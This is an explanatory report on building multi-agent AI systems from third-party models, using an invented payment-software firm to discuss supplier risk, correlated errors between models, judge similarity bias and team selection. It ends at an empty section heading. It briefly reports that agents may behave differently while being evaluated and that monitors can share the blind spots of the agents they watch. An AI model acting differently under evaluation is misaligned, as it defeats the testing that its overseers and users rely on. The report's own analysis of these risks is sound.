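# Using several AI models in a multi-agent system: model diversity, autonomy limits and monitoring for third-party models

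## Agents, models and suppliers

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents divide a job, check one another's work or vote on an answer. Companies use such systems to write code, answer customers, research markets and update records. The company that builds one seldom trains the AI models itself and more often rents them from a supplier, which runs the models on its own machines, charges for their use and keeps their inner workings secret.

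*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. (A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their training.) Only the leading AI companies and some Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the others had built their products on a model that another company could change and that they could not inspect.

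### Models, agents and systems of agents

A model is a trained AI system. In this report it is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, called weights. A model can't open a file or send an email on its own. An agent is a model together with the instructions, memory and tools that let it carry out a task in steps. A tool is ordinary software, such as a function that searches a database or runs a test. The agent uses a tool, takes in the result, and repeats this until it finishes or someone stops it.

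The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds controls (such as access limits and human approvals) and a log of the agent's actions to this list of parts. The model is often the only part that the builder doesn't own. A builder who can't inspect the model has to do most of the safety work in the instructions, tools, controls and log.

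IMDA describes three simple ways to put several agents together. In a sequence, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. Under a supervisor, one agent coordinates specialists and calls on them much as it would a tool. In a swarm, the agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. A supervising agent that divides a job and assigns the parts is also called an orchestrator. The builder need not fix the number of agents in advance. Some systems create their own sub-agents for particular sub-tasks, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

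Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and passed parts of it to sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent running Opus 4. It was also expensive, because multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text in which suppliers measure use) as ordinary chats. The two models came from the same developer and the same model family.

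In the same post, Anthropic judged most coding work a poorer fit than research because fewer of its parts can run side by side. Models have improved a good deal since mid-2025, so that judgement may be out of date. Still, a software firm probably needs a reason other than speed to split its work among agents. One good reason, from the IMDA framework, is that the firm can set each agent's tools and permissions separately, so the agent that writes the code need not be able to release it.

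### A firm that maintains payment software

The example throughout this report is an invented firm that maintains software for taking card payments and issuing refunds for online shops. The firm has set up five agent roles. The planner reads each incoming request, breaks it into tasks and assigns them. The coder changes the software, the reviewer reads each change and looks for faults, and the tester writes and runs tests. The release agent puts the finished version into service, where it handles real money.

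The firm has three models to choose from:

- Model A is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its weights. The firm has done so and runs A on its own machines.
- Model B is closed: the firm can reach it only through the supplier's service, and the supplier keeps the weights secret. This supplier has a long record.
- Model C is also closed. Its supplier is new, and C is the best coder of the three.

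The firm could give all five roles to one model or spread them over two or three. Which model should serve which role is a question for later.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code that people wrote in advance fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools. The payment firm combines the two. A fixed rule requires review and testing before every release, but the coder chooses which files to read and what to try first within its own task.

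### How a request becomes an action

Suppose a shop complains that refunds in Japanese yen come out a hundred times too large. (The software counts money in hundredths, as with cents in a dollar, and the yen has no such unit in everyday use.) The complaint goes to the planner, and the following happens:

1. The firm's software assembles a request. It contains the planner's instructions, the complaint, and a list of available tools with the inputs each one takes. One of these tools hands a task to the coder.
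2. The request goes to the gateway, a piece of software between the agents and the suppliers. The gateway looks up which model serves the planner and forwards the request there. For B or C that means the supplier's service; for A, the firm's own machines.
3. The model produces a response, which may be plain text or a tool call. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs: in this case the tool that starts the coder, and the task "correct refunds in currencies without cents".
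4. The firm's software reads the tool call, checks it against the firm's rules, and carries it out.
5. The result goes back to the model in a new request. The model then produces either a final answer or another tool call.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same flow without the gateway or the check in the fourth step. Once started, the coder repeats this loop many times. Together AI's *Function calling and tool use* gives the example of a failing test, where the model requests the relevant files, a test run to see the failure, an edit, and another test run before it writes a summary. Each of these rounds passes through the gateway separately.

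The open-source project Apache APISIX describes an AI gateway as a traffic control layer between applications and model providers, with one place to set access, routing and usage limits and to collect records. A gateway can also provide a common interface to suppliers whose own interfaces differ. Without one, according to the documentation of kgateway, another gateway, developers must learn each supplier's interface and write separate code for it.

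At the fourth step, the model, which runs on a supplier's machines, has only returned text that proposes an action. It has not touched the firm's files. OpenAI tells developers that they must execute the call themselves and return the result. So, at least for tools that the firm defines itself, the firm can refuse any call, whatever model produced it and however little the firm knows about that model. The firm loses this control if its software carries out every call without checking it.

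When the coder reads a file, its next request sends the file's contents to whichever company serves its model. A firm that rents a model for its coder therefore sends the supplier a good part of its source code.

### Third-party, closed and less trusted

"Third-party models", "closed models" and "models we don't trust" are different categories, though people often treat them as the same. Who trained a model, who runs it, and whether its weights are open are separate facts, and each affects what a builder can do.

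| Model | Who trained it | Who runs it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Another company | The payment firm | Open |
| B | Its supplier | Its supplier | Closed |
| C | Its supplier | Its supplier | Closed |

All three are third-party models, since the firm trained none of them. A model's developer knows what went into it and is in the best position to correct its faults. Whoever runs the model sees the requests and can change it or switch it off. With open weights, the buyer can keep a copy that stays the same and test it in ways that a supplier's service would not allow. The model is still hard to understand, because the weights are billions of numbers with no explanation of what they do. The developer can also publish the weights but keep the training data private.

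Other combinations are fairly common. For example, a firm might pay a cloud company to run model A. It would be using an open-weight model with unchanged weights, but through a supplier that could see its data and suffer an outage.

The table doesn't cover trust. B and C have identical rows, but the firm has good reason to treat them differently, because B's supplier has a long record and C's has hardly any. Calling C less trusted means that the firm has less evidence for judging how C will behave. C may well be the safer of the two, but until someone at the firm can show that it is, the firm has to plan for the possibility that it isn't.

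Staufer and colleagues built this distinction into their index. They wrote "None" where they could confirm that a product lacked a feature or practice, and "None found" where they had found no public information. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. A buyer would be wrong to treat those 135 entries as failures or to ignore them.

Whether a model is closed doesn't determine whether it can be trusted. In IBM Think's *When one AI model isn't enough*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, objected to the instinct that closed, curated systems are safer than open ones. "It's not actually about open versus closed," he said, but about a chain of trust that people can build in either. IBM offers its own open models, so Goodhart is not a neutral source, but he seems right. Open weights make some evidence easier to get, though someone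 still has to collect it.

### Three problems with outside models

Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake. In the yen refund example, the coder, the reviewer and the tester might all run on a model that tends to assume every currency has hundredths. The coder writes the fault, the reviewer misses it, and the tester writes a test that expects the wrong amount, so all three agree on a refund that is a hundred times too large. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls this failure "monoculture collapse" and notes that it is hard to spot because it looks like successful checking from the outside. If the reviewer and the tester each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are independent, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same faults, one in ten gets past both, because the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

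A supplier can also withdraw a model or change it. Staufer and colleagues list price changes, outages and safety regressions (a newer version that behaves less safely than the older one) among the dangers of many products depending on a few models. A firm will notice a withdrawal because requests start to fail, but it may notice an unannounced change only through a slow rise in bad code. A replacement doesn't always work with the old model's interface, even when it comes from the same supplier. OpenAI requires developers to use a newer interface for tool calls with its flagship GPT-6 Astra, while its examples for the older interface use GPT-5.6.

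Buyers also can't inspect a closed model, even when the service runs perfectly. The payment firm can send C any number of test requests and study the responses, but it can't examine the weights or the training data. Outside testing is also limited because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies mention, agents built on language models may behave differently while they are being evaluated. A product can also put another layer between the buyer and the model. In HubSpot's Breeze, a service businesses use to build agents, the platform picks the model automatically, and Staufer and colleagues observe that neither the platform nor the business can fully see what the other contributes.

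All three problems come from reliance on other companies' models. A second supplier helps against withdrawal. If B disappears, the work can continue with C, provided that the firm already has a contract for C and someone has tried it in B's roles.

Using a second supplier may do little against shared mistakes. Two suppliers can serve the same open-weight model, in which case using both protects the firm against outages but adds no model diversity. Even models from different developers often fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually more accurate, so a firm that buys the two best models may get two that fail together. Gradient Institute recommends checks that work by different methods, such as human review and fixed rules, alongside models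 with different training. In the yen case, a few lines of ordinary code that refuse any refund larger than the original payment would stop many of the faulty refunds, whichever model made the error.

A second supplier adds to the inspection problem. With B and C, the firm has to test two closed models, read two companies' documents and follow their changes, and it sends its source code to two places. Staufer and colleagues note that the industry's concentration on a few models also has a benefit, because evaluators can put all their effort into understanding those few. Similarly, a single firm can study one model far more closely than it can study three.

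Giving Model A all five roles would help with two of the problems, because no supplier can withdraw the copy on the firm's machines and the firm can test it as often and as deeply as it likes. But the reviewer and tester would then be likely to share the coder's blind spots.

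## How often different models make the same mistakes

The payment firm can use different models for its reviewer and tester than for its coder, but this helps only to the extent that the models miss different faults. Knowing who developed two models isn't enough to work out how many of the same faults they miss, so someone has to measure the overlap.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same question with human programmers. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two given versions will both fail on one input in a million.

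*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program took in simulated radar points, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

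Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' shared teachers don't explain the excess.

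Some of these faults are understandable. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

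Knight and Leveson cautioned that their findings might not generalize, because the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and other problems might give different results. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

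Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It kept the original specification and used 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more of these 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

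Changing the programming language made almost no difference to the joint failures. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. All of these inputs are among the 429 joint failures, so at least 416 must be common to all three languages.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to passages where the specification is especially hard or ambiguous, whereas Knight and Leveson had ruled out ambiguity as the cause of the common faults they found. If Ron and colleagues are right about the agents, a different model won't always help, because it works from the same text. In the yen example, the planner gives the coder the task "correct refunds in currencies without cents", which leaves unclear how to handle the Kuwaiti dinar, a currency that divides into a thousand parts. The coder, reviewer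 and tester all start from that phrase, so they could easily misread it in the same way even if they were three models from three developers.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible teams of three programs, and the average number of failures fell by a factor of three, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team. More than two-thirds of the teams had no failures. If failures were independent, as the theory behind voting assumes, the average team would have failed less than once in the million inputs (arithmetic), which is a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

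### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests make it possible to count shared errors across hundreds of models. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets:

- answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models;
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University;
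- ratings by 20 models of how well a résumé suited a job, for 1,800 pairings, some of which the researchers also rated by hand.

For the two leaderboards, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. The résumé ratings have no wrong options to match, so they compared how far each model's rating differed from the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, those differences had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

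Models from the same developer shared more of their wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more of them. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5 points more of its wrong answers with other models, even after controlling for developer. On Helm, therefore, choosing two strong models increased the overlap more than choosing two from the same developer, while on Hugging Face it increased the overlap less.

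Models with different names and makers can also give nearly identical wrong answers, so a builder who picks them for variety may get almost none. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, and it doesn't show how many such questions there were. A code reviewer's verdict is yes or no, so two wrong verdicts always match, and the payment firm needs to know how often both reviewers are wrong at once. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both how often models are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match. It divides the number of cases in which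 both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. For two independent models that are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions, arithmetic gives 1% over 19%, or about 5%. For two copies of one model that always answer alike, it gives 100%.

Errors in forecasts of real events also correlate strongly, but the reported correlations should be discounted. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the outcomes had probably leaked into the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were both extremely confident and right. Excluding them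 changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

Leakage is probably a smaller problem than the way the correlation is measured. Both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome, so they move together even when the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who say 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, although neither leans towards "yes" or "no". Spiro compares his result with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that older research reported among human forecasters, but the comparison holds only if that research calculated errors the same way on the same kind of question. His finding that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" is better evidence of a shared fault.

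Most of these models are old. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and many of the models on the two leaderboards date from 2024. There is less evidence on newer models, and it is mixed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models, up to GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 were wrong, so no method of choosing or voting among their answers could have got those problems right. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 problems may also have a wrong official answer, which would look the same as a shared error.

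*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scores how far models' responses deviate from what each of 62 tasks called for. Most of the leading models had very similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two that deviated least, a Claude and a Gemini model, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. This suggests that two of the best models need not fail alike on every kind of work, although the set of tasks is small and measuring deviation is different from counting right and wrong answers. No comparable measurement seems to have been published yet for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so a firm that uses the newest models has to extrapolate or run its own test.

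### Similarity between a model and its judge

Good models agree a great deal simply because they are both right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which already makes 82% agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, that takes this part out. It uses the probability that each model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question. The calculation has three steps, shown here with invented numbers for questions with four options:

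1. **Observed agreement.** For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that both would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities. Average this over all the questions. Suppose the result is 0.74.
2. **Chance agreement.** Find the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, say 0.8 for both. Two unrelated models would both pick the correct option 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time. They would both go wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time and, with three wrong options available, would land on the same one in a third of those cases, which adds 0.013. The total is 0.653.
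3. **Excess agreement.** Subtract chance agreement from observed agreement and divide by the largest excess possible: (0.74 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.25.

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Higher values mean more similar mistakes, and negative values mean the models agree less often than that. An earlier measure, error consistency, treated two different wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them as disagreement. If a supplier doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, CAPA also works with a probability of 1 for the answer given and 0 for the rest. The payment firm could calculate it for B and C from their answers alone.

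Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models as judges, which mark other models' answers much as the firm's reviewer marks the coder's work. They had each model answer 8,707 hard exam questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the CAPA between each model and each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

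All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. More accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a good judge, so Goel and colleagues removed the effect of accuracy statistically. Marks still rose with similarity for every judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen 41%.

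Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on Helm. They explain that a judge without the answer key compares each answer with the one it would have given, so it passes wrong answers that it shares and fails right answers to questions it would have got wrong. Judges in their data overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. In the payment firm, a reviewer that resembles the coder would approve more of the coder's changes, and someone looking only at the approval rate would think the code was good.

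These judges were open-weight models from 2024 marking exam answers, so the size of the effect is unknown for today's models reviewing code. But the explanation isn't specific to models from that year. It also applies to a program that monitors agents for harmful actions, which can miss the same things the monitored agent's model would miss.

### How much agreement is too much

All of these comparisons need a baseline estimate of how often unrelated models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, one of the studies this criticism applies to.

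They mainly object that the usual baselines account for how accurate each model is but not for how hard each question is. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and every model gets them right. On the other 20%, each model is right half the time, independently of the others. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions. A baseline built on accuracy alone predicts that two models will both be wrong on 1% of questions (10% × 10%), but they will both be wrong on 5% (20% × 50% × 50%). The excess looks like the result of shared training or copying, but in this example it comes entirely from differences in question difficulty.

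Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Hugging Face and Helm data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they let difficulty vary, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Then they showed that this correction can also hide a real connection. They fitted the same method to OpenAI's models alone, which very likely share designs and training data, and found almost no excess agreement. When they added other companies' models, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes, so when it is fitted only to OpenAI's models, a blind spot they all share looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain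 away any pattern of agreement.

Jo and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about the models on HELM. Those models may fail independently once difficulty is accounted for, or they may all be so alike that the data can't reveal the errors they share. The Hugging Face results are clearer. The models there fell into two groups that seemed to follow developer and model family, rather than overall accuracy or skill at particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models do share some errors beyond what difficulty explains.

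The payment firm does not need to resolve all of this uncertainty. If the reviewer and the tester both pass a faulty refund, the shop loses the same amount whether the fault was hard to see or the two models had learned from the same bad examples. Knight and Leveson made this point in 1986, writing that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". The choice of baseline does not change the counts of joint failures, though they may not hold for other models or questions.

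The best remedy depends on why the models make the same mistake. When a case is hard for every model, swapping the reviewer's model gains little. The firm would do better with a clearer task or another kind of check, such as the fixed rule that refuses any refund larger than the payment. When two models share a gap in their training, a model trained on other data could handle the cases they miss. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes such shared gaps mathematically for simple classifiers. If a rare kind of case is missing from a shared dataset, every model trained on it can fail on that case, however accurate the models are otherwise, and retraining on the same data doesn't help.

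More data helps, but slowly. If a type of case makes up one in 1,000 examples, a random set of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of containing none, and a set of 3,000 has about a 5% chance. Language models train on far more examples than this, but refunds in unusual currencies are probably rare in every developer's data.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Most of these studies compare models two at a time. A firm with three models can't use the correlation between each pair to work out how often all three will fail together, as a small example shows.

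Three models answer yes/no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. Everything in the table is arithmetic.

| How the errors fall | Correlation of each pair | A given pair both wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Half the time, all three share one outcome | 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.05% | 6.4% |
| Mostly in pairs | 0.5 | 5.5% | 1% | 14.5% |

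If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Exactly two models are wrong in 2.7% of cases (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), and all three are wrong in 0.1%.

In the second row, the three models behave as a single model with probability 0.5, and are then wrong 10% of the time. Otherwise their errors are independent, and the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The majority's overall error rate is the average of the two, 6.4%.

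In the third row, each of the three pairs of models is wrong while the other model is right on 4.5% of questions, and all three models are wrong on 1%. Each model belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong 4.5% + 4.5% + 1% = 10% of the time, as before. But the majority is now wrong 3 × 4.5% + 1% = 14.5% of the time, which is worse than using one model. The vote never corrects an error here, because whenever one model is wrong, at least one other is wrong too.

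The second and third rows have the same accuracy and pairwise correlation, so the firm needs to know how often all three models fail together to tell them apart. At a pairwise correlation of 0.5, that rate can be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. As it rises across that range, the majority's error rate falls from 14.5% to 5.5% (arithmetic).

Which pattern is worse also depends on the rule for combining the models' answers. Instead of taking a vote, the payment firm lets a change go ahead only if there are no objections. Suppose any disagreement among the three models goes to a person, who settles it correctly. Then errors get through only when all three models are wrong, which happens 5.05% of the time in the second row and 1% in the third. The third row's pattern, which did worse under majority voting, now lets through about a fifth as many errors as the second. The models disagree on 13.5% of questions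 in both rows, so the person has the same amount of work.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports results for real models that are closer to the second row, with the whole group failing together more often than the pairwise correlations would suggest. All 67 models failed on 13 of the 298 problems in a harder mathematics set. A statistical model with one shared cause of error, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted about an eighth as many. The size of that gap is uncertain, and an earlier version of the analysis used the wrong kind of correlation and produced a 32-fold gap on the other set of problems.

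Some designs for agent systems nevertheless rely on a formula that uses pairwise correlation alone. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose running every small task on several cheap models and taking a vote. They work at the company Lyzr, and they claim 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. To allow for correlated errors, they state a general upper limit on how often the vote is wrong:

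(1 − correlation) × (error rate of an independent vote) + correlation × (error rate of one agent)

For the example above, this gives 0.5 × 2.8% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.4%, which is right for the second row. The third row has the same correlation and individual error rates, but its majority is wrong 14.5% of the time, so the limit doesn't hold in general. The proof assumes that correlated agents are all right or all wrong together, which excludes errors that only two agents share.

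Even if the formula is right, it doesn't support the claim. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at about 0.08. For agents that are wrong 5% of the time, the formula allows an error rate of 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is over a thousand times the claimed rate. They also write that 11 such agents could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but the formula then gives 0.99 × 5% = 4.95%, about the same as a single agent's error rate. The 0.08 estimate may also be too low. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, the ordinary correlation between two models' right-or-wrong scores averaged 0.53 on the first set of mathematics problems.

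The payment firm can measure how often its reviewer and tester miss the same faults without using the formula. It could take faults from its own past releases, put them back into copies of the code, and record which ones the reviewer, the tester or both miss. It would need many faults for this trial. If one fault in a hundred gets past both, a trial with 100 faults has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of showing none, and the firm could wrongly conclude that its two checkers never fail together.

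## Choosing a model for each role

Several models can work together in two ways. They can all answer the same question, with some rule for combining their answers, in which case a weaker model is worth including only if it is often right where the others are wrong. Or they can divide the work, as the payment firm's planner, coder and reviewer do. A model that is mediocre at most things can then still be the best choice for its one job.

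### Picking models to answer the same question

The simplest method is to take the most accurate models available. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, tested whether a builder does better by also measuring how the models' mistakes overlap. Their method, C²-MAS, has five steps:

1. Give every candidate the same multiple-choice questions. Record its accuracy and the probability it gives to each option.
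2. For each pair of models, calculate Yule's Q, which measures how far the two are right and wrong on the same questions.
3. For each pair, calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how differently the two spread their probability over the options.
4. Combine a team's average accuracy, average Q and average divergence into one score. A low Q and a high divergence raise the score.
5. Start with one model and keep adding whichever model raises the score most, until the team is full. Repeat this from every possible starting model and keep the best team.

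The last step is a greedy search, which makes the best available choice each time and never goes back. It is fast but can miss the best team. With 11 candidates and teams of three, there are only 165 possible teams, so a builder with a short list could score them all.

Calculating Yule's Q takes only four counts. Suppose the payment firm shows its three models 100 past changes to its software and asks whether each one contains a fault. In these invented results, C judges 82 changes correctly, and A and B each judge 78 correctly.

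| Pair | Both right | Only C right | Only the other right | Both wrong | Yule's Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 70 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0.76 |
| C and B | 64 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0.01 |

Q is the difference between two products divided by their sum. The first product multiplies the two counts where the models agree (both right × both wrong), and the second multiplies the two where they differ (only C right × only the other right). For C and A, the products are 700 and 96, so Q is 604 / 796 = 0.76. For C and B, they are 256 and 252, so Q is 4 / 508 = 0.01. A Q of 0 means that the models' errors are unrelated, and 1 is the maximum. A and B are equally accurate, but A shares far more of C's errors.

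Q is unstable in small trials. If C and B had been wrong together on six changes instead of four, with the same accuracy, their Q would have been 0.35. If they had never been wrong together, it would have been −1, the lowest possible value, no matter how few changes the firm had tried. Teng and colleagues averaged each pair's Q over several sets of questions to get more stable estimates.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two models' answer probabilities differ, which a count of right and wrong answers leaves out. Suppose one model gives two options 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. Both choose the same option, but the second is much less confident. The calculation averages the two sets of probabilities, measures how far each set is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. The result here is 0.09, on a scale from 0 for identical probabilities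 to 1 when the models give no probability to any of the same options. A builder can calculate it only if the supplier reveals the probabilities.

C²-MAS puts the three parts on a common scale, based on how much each varies among the candidates, then adds them with weights of 1 for accuracy, 0.13 for the Q term and 0.05 for the divergence term. A model with unusual errors can therefore be chosen over a slightly more accurate one, but not over a much more accurate one.

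Teng and colleagues tried this on 11 open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from different developers, and picked a team of three for each of seven test sets. A formula fitted to practice questions weighted the three models' answers. Teams picked by C²-MAS answered 75.52% of questions correctly, compared with 74.72% for teams picked by accuracy alone. The gain of 0.8 points is small but probably real (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16). Both methods picked the same team on four of the seven test sets, so the whole gain came from the other three, where it averaged 1.87 points. On six further test sets, the gain was 0.31 points.

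Most of the benefit came from adding Yule's Q. Averaged over four ways of combining the answers, accuracy alone gave 74.69%, adding Q gave 75.09%, and adding the divergence as well gave 75.21%. A firm that can't get probabilities from its suppliers would lose little by leaving the divergence out.

Like many of the measures in the previous section, this score measures pairs of models, so it can't show how often all three fail together. A firm with three models can count those cases directly. It should also check whether it needs a team, because GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, scored 79.12% on the same seven test sets by itself.

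### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a far larger benefit. In its tests, two different agents did better than sixteen identical ones.

Yang and colleagues explain this with the idea of an effective channel, an independent source of information about the right answer. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way supply one channel between them. In their mathematical model, each new channel has some chance of uncovering a given piece of missing evidence. If that chance is 50%, one channel leaves at most half of the original uncertainty, two leave a quarter, and four leave about 6%. Copies of an agent add cost but hardly any channels, so accuracy soon stops rising. They acknowledge that the model is idealised, since it assumes that every channel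 is equally likely to find every piece of evidence.

Yang and colleagues estimate the number of effective channels from how much the agents' written responses differ, because counting the channels directly requires knowing the right answers. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then use these lists to calculate a figure that ranges from 1, when all the responses are the same, to the number of responses, when they have nothing in common. By their formula, two responses with a similarity of 0.9 out of 1 count as about 1.2 channels.

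The experiment used three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, on seven test sets. The agents either voted or debated for four rounds. Some groups also had different personas, which are instructions such as "You are a careful logician". These are the results for voting:

| What differs between the agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy with that many |
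|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.3% |
| Persona | 8 | 65.4% |
| Model | 4 | 67.3% |
| Model and persona | 2 | 67.7% |

The two agents in the main result differed in both model and persona. When only the models differed, it took four agents to match the sixteen.

Sixteen identical agents are also a weaker baseline than they seem. Yang and colleagues found that performance stops improving at about four identical agents, so the other twelve added almost nothing. The 65.3% is an average over three groups, each made up of copies of a different model, so a mixed team can beat it without beating the best group. For example, if the three groups scored 75%, 65% and 55%, a mixed team scoring 68% would beat their 65% average, but using only the best model would score higher.

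The gain looks so much larger than the one from C²-MAS because the baselines differed. Teng and colleagues compared their teams with an already diverse team of three accurate models from three developers, while Yang and colleagues compared theirs with copies of an average model. A builder who runs many copies of one average model might see something like the larger gain, but one who has already picked good models from several developers should expect the smaller one.

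The estimated number of channels is also a poor guide to which models to pick. On ARC, a set of school science questions, giving identical models different personas raised the estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Personas seem to change how agents write more than how accurately they answer. Using different models raised the estimate only to 1.25, but accuracy rose to 83.8%.

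### When copies of the best model win

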